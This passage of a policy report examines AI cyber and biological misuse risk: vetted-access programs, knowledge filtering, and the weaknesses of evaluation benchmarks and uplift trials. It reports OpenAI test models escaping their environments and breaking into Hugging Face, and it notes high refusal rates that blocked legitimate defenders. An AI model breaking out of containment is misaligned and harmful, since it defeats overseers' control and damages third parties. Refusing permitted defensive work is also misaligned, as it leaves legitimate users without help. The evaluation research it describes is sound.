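The discovery also put websites in danger. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before site owners could update. The fear had some basis. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies detected attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), AI also helped defenders test their fixes, and may since have made unpatched servers easier to target.

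Site owners around the world rushed to install the patches. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), which asks whether the industry overreacted, reports that some owners took their sites offline as a precaution and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Accounts of the damage differ. On October 30, Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted, but the headline of Ferreira's article five days later described the attack as ravaging servers. If there was little damage, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the patches and shutdowns may have worked.

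### What developers have tried to remove

Very little is public about removing cyber knowledge from language models. The main examples are Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment, GRAM's cybersecurity module, and the filter that Moonshot AI applied to its Kimi model. The best-known filtering experiments, *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's, targeted weapons instead.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid harming defenders by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge. Where a topic served both sides, they favored the parts primarily useful to attackers. Unlearning still removed much of their models' knowledge of ordinary computer security. They warn that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, "may harm defenders as much as attackers".

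GRAM's results measure only how well a model predicts papers, and the general part of its corpus still contained a large amount of code. A model with the cybersecurity module switched off might be bad at predicting a paper on encryption but still be able to spot a mistake in a program, though nobody has published a test of this.

Moonshot did measure a practical skill, finding and exploiting flaws, and its filtered model kept about nine tenths of its score. The filter may have missed a lot of security text, or most of the score may have come from general programming ability. A developer could test this by training several models with progressively stricter security filters and the same amount of ordinary code. If the scores leveled off well above zero, programming ability would be the more likely explanation.

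No published experiment appears to have removed text about attacks, kept text about defense, and then measured how well the model could both exploit and repair programs. It would be worth trying, since biology also looked hard to filter before *Deep Ignorance*. Another reason to try is that many proposed ways of controlling AI systems rely on computer security, so a model that knew less about breaking into computers might be easier to contain.

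### Access for vetted defenders

AI companies have meanwhile put more effort into deciding who may use the knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The request would be the same whether the user wanted to fix them or exploit them, so restrictions meant to stop attackers had also obstructed legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from leading models.

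OpenAI expanded the program in April and reorganized it in August under the name Daybreak. Anthropic runs two programs of its own.

| Program | Who can join | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved people and organizations doing authorized defensive work | General models without the usual screening of security requests |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved users whose work includes advanced vulnerability research or authorized attacks | Models trained for security work |
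| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organizations in April 2026, with about 150 more announced in June | Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals with legitimate purposes | Anthropic's models without certain safeguards against cyber misuse |

For Daybreak, OpenAI checks users' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors their activity, and requires legal statements from them. Since September it has required individual users to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. It is also cautious about customers who ask it to keep no record of their sessions or who reach its models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do. These conditions concern the person, the account and the purpose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* still says the checks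 are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

OpenAI used a set of requests about advanced attack techniques to test how much difference access makes. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with all safeguards on and 2 percent with Daybreak Blue, which turns off the screening. The difference was small because the model itself still refused. The specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent.

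The gap in ability was much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of building attacks from known flaws, but the general model did better on a harder test of the same skill under its standard limits. The general model also did better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. The two models therefore differed mostly in which requests they refused. This doesn't show that programming alone is enough, since the general model had presumably been trained on plenty of security writing too.

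The next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, seems to have gained more ability from its extra training. OpenAI introduced it in November for a limited group of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

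Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. It also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI rates the model at its Critical level. In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that the stage that includes finding flaws and building attacks was often the hardest part of an operation and could take years against a valuable target.

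Vetting also requires defenders to trust the company. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some feared that the company would train competing products on their work. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse.

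### More flaws than repairs

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. By May 2026, its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, which have public code and often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and classified 6,202 of them as high or critical.

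People then checked 1,752 of those 6,202 suspected flaws. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62 percent rate held for the rest, the total would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds this small number suspicious and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. The company says the number is small because many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and there are too few people to do the work. Repairs went faster when companies fixed their own code. Customers of Anthropic's security tool used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

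These results show that vetted defenders can find and fix a great many flaws, but they don't show how well the vetting works. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often approved users misused the models and how many attackers and legitimate defenders the checks turned away. The companies' announcements don't include those figures.

### Control by user or by subject?

OpenAI argues that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. The PHP case supports this, since a working attack led to the repair. The overlap between security and programming supports it too. Access controls, like classifiers, are much easier to change than a training corpus.

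These controls can fail if someone steals an approved account or lies about their purpose. They can also exclude people who need help. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find it harder to prove a professional role than an employee of a large security company would. Cost is another obstacle. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

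Vetting users doesn't help when a model goes beyond its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository for AI code. OpenAI was testing its own models, so there was no outside customer to vet. It has since trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident to teach it to access only the systems it has permission to use.

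A model with less offensive knowledge might do less damage in such a case, or if someone downloaded it and ran it without supervision. The best candidates for removal are probably specialist facts about particular targets, such as the equipment in a power grid. Few programmers need these facts, and they may be concentrated in a small number of documents. The engineers who protect the grid do need them, so a developer would have to give those engineers a version of the model that keeps them. A capable agent might also find the equipment's manual and work out the rest.

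GRAM would combine the two approaches by giving each user only the modules they need. But nobody has shown that a module can hold the ability to carry out cyberattacks when much of that ability may come from ordinary code. Until someone does, access controls will have to be the main safeguard.

Vetted access also gives defenders a head start. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely to the public. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before other companies had such models. Some open-source maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

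## What do tests built on harm categories measure, and what do they miss?

A company has to find out what its model can do before it can decide which users to vet. Testers starting from our vaccine paper could write a *knowledge question*, such as which cells made the antibodies. They could write a *troubleshooting task*, in which the model has to explain why a similar experiment went wrong. Or they could run an *uplift trial*, which compares the results of people who work with an AI model to those of people who have only the internet.

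AI companies define their thresholds for biological weapons by an actor, a level of uplift and a consequence. Knowledge questions measure none of these. Troubleshooting tasks are closer to real help but still leave out the person being helped. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants, and even a trial cannot ethically measure the consequence.

### Right answers without the biology

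Most of the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge relied on WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Presumably the right answers are often longer because the question writers added qualifications to make them strictly correct. A model that had learned to choose the longest answer would appear to know a good deal about biological weapons.

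The researchers' first stricter version leaves out the 405 questions that three other models all got right from the answer choices alone. If those models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions (1,273 / 4³).

The second version has 1,076 questions and corrects for the length of the answers. Because a model rates each answer separately, this version leaves out questions that need the full list, such as those with the answer "all of the above".

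After the strongest filtering, the model still scored well above chance on the first version but not on the second. Judged by the second version, then, the filter removed nearly all of the measured knowledge, but judged by the first, it removed only part. The model may have done better on the first version because it could compare the answers and rule out implausible ones.

The researchers rewrote papers to make the biology wrong and trained models on them, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further. Instead, the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers still sounded enough like biology to help the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything true.

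Even a set of questions with no shortcuts would test only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write that real biological risk may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. They chose multiple choice because it is standard, takes few resources to run, and works on models not trained to hold a conversation.

### Troubleshooting in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about practical problems in virology, with images. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biology requests, describes the test as a step toward the laboratory.

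Guessing correctly on this test is much harder. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly which ones are true. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten. Experts averaged 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and permission to use anything except AI and their colleagues.

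Models had passed that level by 2025, when the best one outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports a score of 58 percent. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, but models already exceed that average, so the test can no longer show when a new model reaches it.

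Small differences in score don't mean much either. When Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59 percent to 55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order.

Experts wrote the questions in technical language, so a high score shows that a model can help someone who already knows how to describe the problem. A novice might not notice that anything had gone wrong, or might describe it so badly that the model gives the wrong advice.

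### Trials on a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials from early 2026 tested whether novices benefit, with very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did longer tasks under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

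Novices answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and just over 17 percent with it. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of right answers rose by a smaller factor. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, compared with 22.2 percent for experts. On many of the tests, a model working alone did better than novices using AI, so the novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could have.

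AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. Novices with AI scored 53 percent and those without it 58 percent. The researchers think this is because they had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. (They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.) If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding and explaining the literature, which people need less when they already have the right paper.

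In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

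The researchers had chosen those models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but people with AI did not complete the three core tasks more often than people without it. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

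But the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that even a true doubling of the odds would have produced a significant result only about 36 percent of the time. By combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

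### Bad hands or bad advice?

Some people took the laboratory result as evidence that *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes only from practice, matters. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them finished, and the other 44 apparently failed in the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate in the lab could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent).

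Choosing materials takes no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody has yet published one of this size with newer models.

Whether novices were held back by poor manual skill or by wrong advice matters for filtering. Removing papers from a corpus does not change a novice's manual skill. If wrong advice was the obstacle, it will shrink as models learn more, unless developers keep the relevant knowledge out. SecureBio, where some of the reanalysis was done, has a position in this debate. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), which SecureBio published, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience to prevent misuse.

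Companies' own trials have been much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven leading companies to have reported a trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results as 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that average scores in a later virology trial were 0.27 for the control group and up to 0.68 with the new model.

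In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared its Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. Twenty novices wrote plans, ten with each model, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. A comparison like this can show whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available, but not whether either model helps. Because nearly everyone scored zero, this test could hardly have shown a difference between the two models.

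The figures 4.16, 2.53 and 1.4 measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared directly. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. It recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the study design or exactly what the researchers are estimating.

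### Does virology count as a loss or a success?

Researchers who remove knowledge from a model also have to test what it has kept. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, includes virology questions, which three teams classified in three different ways.

| Study | Target of removal | Where MMLU's virology questions count | How a lower virology score would appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues (WMDP) | Knowledge relevant to weapons | Among the subjects to keep | As damage, but mostly lost in the average |
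| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Among six medical subjects to forget | As success |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | In neither of the two scores for what to keep | Not at all |

Each choice makes sense by itself. Rathi and Radford had defined medicine to include virology, so they wanted the model to fail virology questions. They used MMLU's biology questions to check for unintended damage. O'Brien and colleagues used one score for 53 subjects far from the target and another for high school and college biology, which they called relevant but benign. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP. A working filter should make a model do worse on questions that resemble the target, so it would be odd to count that against the filter.

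But a vaccine laboratory works in that overlap. Suppose removal lowers a model's virology score from 50 percent to 25 percent, which is chance. An average of 57 equally weighted subjects would fall by less than half a point. Rathi and Radford's scoring would count the loss as a success, and the two *Deep Ignorance* scores would not reflect it. The laboratory would find all three models equally useless, but a reader who compared the headline results might conclude that all three methods had spared useful science.

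Tests of harmless knowledge can miss damage in any subject that a harm category shares with ordinary work. The closer a question is to the boundary between harmful and harmless, the stronger the reason to exclude it from the score, so the score ends up covering questions that removing harmful knowledge was unlikely to affect. High school biology questions are a fair test of whether a filter has ruined a model for students, but they don't measure how much knowledge useful to a virologist the filter has removed.

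Researchers could avoid this by reporting the overlapping subjects as a third score, without calling a drop good or bad. The WMDP team came close by listing virology separately, which lets readers see what its models lost there. Even better, virologists could mark the questions that their harmless work depends on. They would probably disagree about some, as the biodefense professionals did about some papers.

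### Which harms get tested?

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows how unevenly a company can test different harms.

| Domain | Tests in the card |
| --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Five automated tests, probing by experts and non-experts, and a team exercise |
| Chemical weapons | Probing by experts |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No section |
| Cyberattack | Four tests of practical skill, such as exploiting software flaws |
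| Influence operations | A simulated campaign |
| Child safety, self-harm, election integrity | Tests of how the model responds to users |

The judgment on chemistry rests on ratings from a few people, who disagreed. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated it as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The card also includes an organic chemistry test, but lists it among the model's ordinary scientific abilities and doesn't connect it to weapons.

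The lack of a nuclear section matches Anthropic's current policy, which has no nuclear threshold. An earlier Anthropic card did have a heading for radiological and nuclear risks, on the same page as the heading for chemical risks, while the biology results ran for about ten pages. Much of the expertise needed to test a model for nuclear risks is classified, and a company may do work it doesn't publish. Still, a reader who saw "CBRN" on an older card could easily have assumed that all four kinds of risk got similar attention.

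Even in biology, the most demanding new tests cover only part of the category. In an outside review of how Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company already treats several models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model could replace leading experts.

For harms that depend more on behavior than on knowledge, companies mostly test whether the model complies with harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud and with planning violent attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports better results in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse results in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. These tests measure how well a model's safeguards work, but not how much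 damage the model could do if someone got past them.

The simulated influence campaign does test ability. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models already do so well on the test and because the targets are simulated, not human. The Virology Capabilities Test differs from the laboratory trial in the same way, since performance on a test may not match results in practice.

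### Skills outside the category

A harm category's name encourages testers to ask about the subject it names. Their tests can therefore miss harmful help from a model that draws on other subjects, or on several at once.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do practical molecular biology with software tools and laboratory robots. It compared eight models with human experts, using 175 hours of expert work, and the agents matched or exceeded the experts. A model needs both biology and programming to do well, so neither a set of virology questions nor a set of cybersecurity questions would measure the whole ability. Robots could also make a novice's lack of manual skill matter less, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2025 laboratory result.

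In the team exercise reported in Anthropic's card, five biologists each worked with an expert in using AI. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included a plant disease specialist. Those two scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. There were only five teams, and none worked without AI. But the result suggests that a model can help a trained person do competent work in a neighboring field, which a test of novices wouldn't detect.

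The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks found it very strong at broad tasks such as planning logistics and reviewing literature. A forget set of virology papers would contain almost nothing about logistics. The experts also found errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught these errors, while others included them in their plans. How dangerous an answer is, whether right or wrong, depends on the user, and the test questions don't take the user into account.

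### The case for narrow tests

Despite these gaps, question sets are still useful alongside trials, because a company can put the same questions to every new model, and to several versions of it during training, then compare the scores. Nobody could repeat a 153-person laboratory trial that often. The trial took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended. Its results described an older generation of models by the time Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026.

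Narrow tests are also easier to publish. Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity and national security experts decide whether it was safe to release their results. WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions, so any laboratory can use it. This has let many teams check one another's work on filtering and unlearning, and it allowed O'Brien and colleagues to discover the longest-answer shortcut. But once a test is public, people and models can find the answers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants came across questions from two of the tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

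People can also notice when a test tied to a particular threat fails. Anthropic sets a threshold for a notable score on each automated test of whether a model can help with known biological weapons. It plans to retire one of these tests, on DNA design, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work. A vaguer test of "dangerous biology" would have made this possible flaw harder to find.

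Evaluators usually combine the approaches by using cheap tests to decide when an expensive one is worthwhile. A low score on knowledge questions is some reassurance, provided that the model can't look up the answers. A high score is a reason to run a trial to find out whether anyone could use the knowledge.

The reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests another way to test models. Once Rodriguez and colleagues knew which decisions had gone wrong, they could check whether newer models still gave the same bad advice. A test built from such records would include the novices' own vague questions, which experts writing an exam would not think to ask. A company could run it on every new model without any laboratory work.
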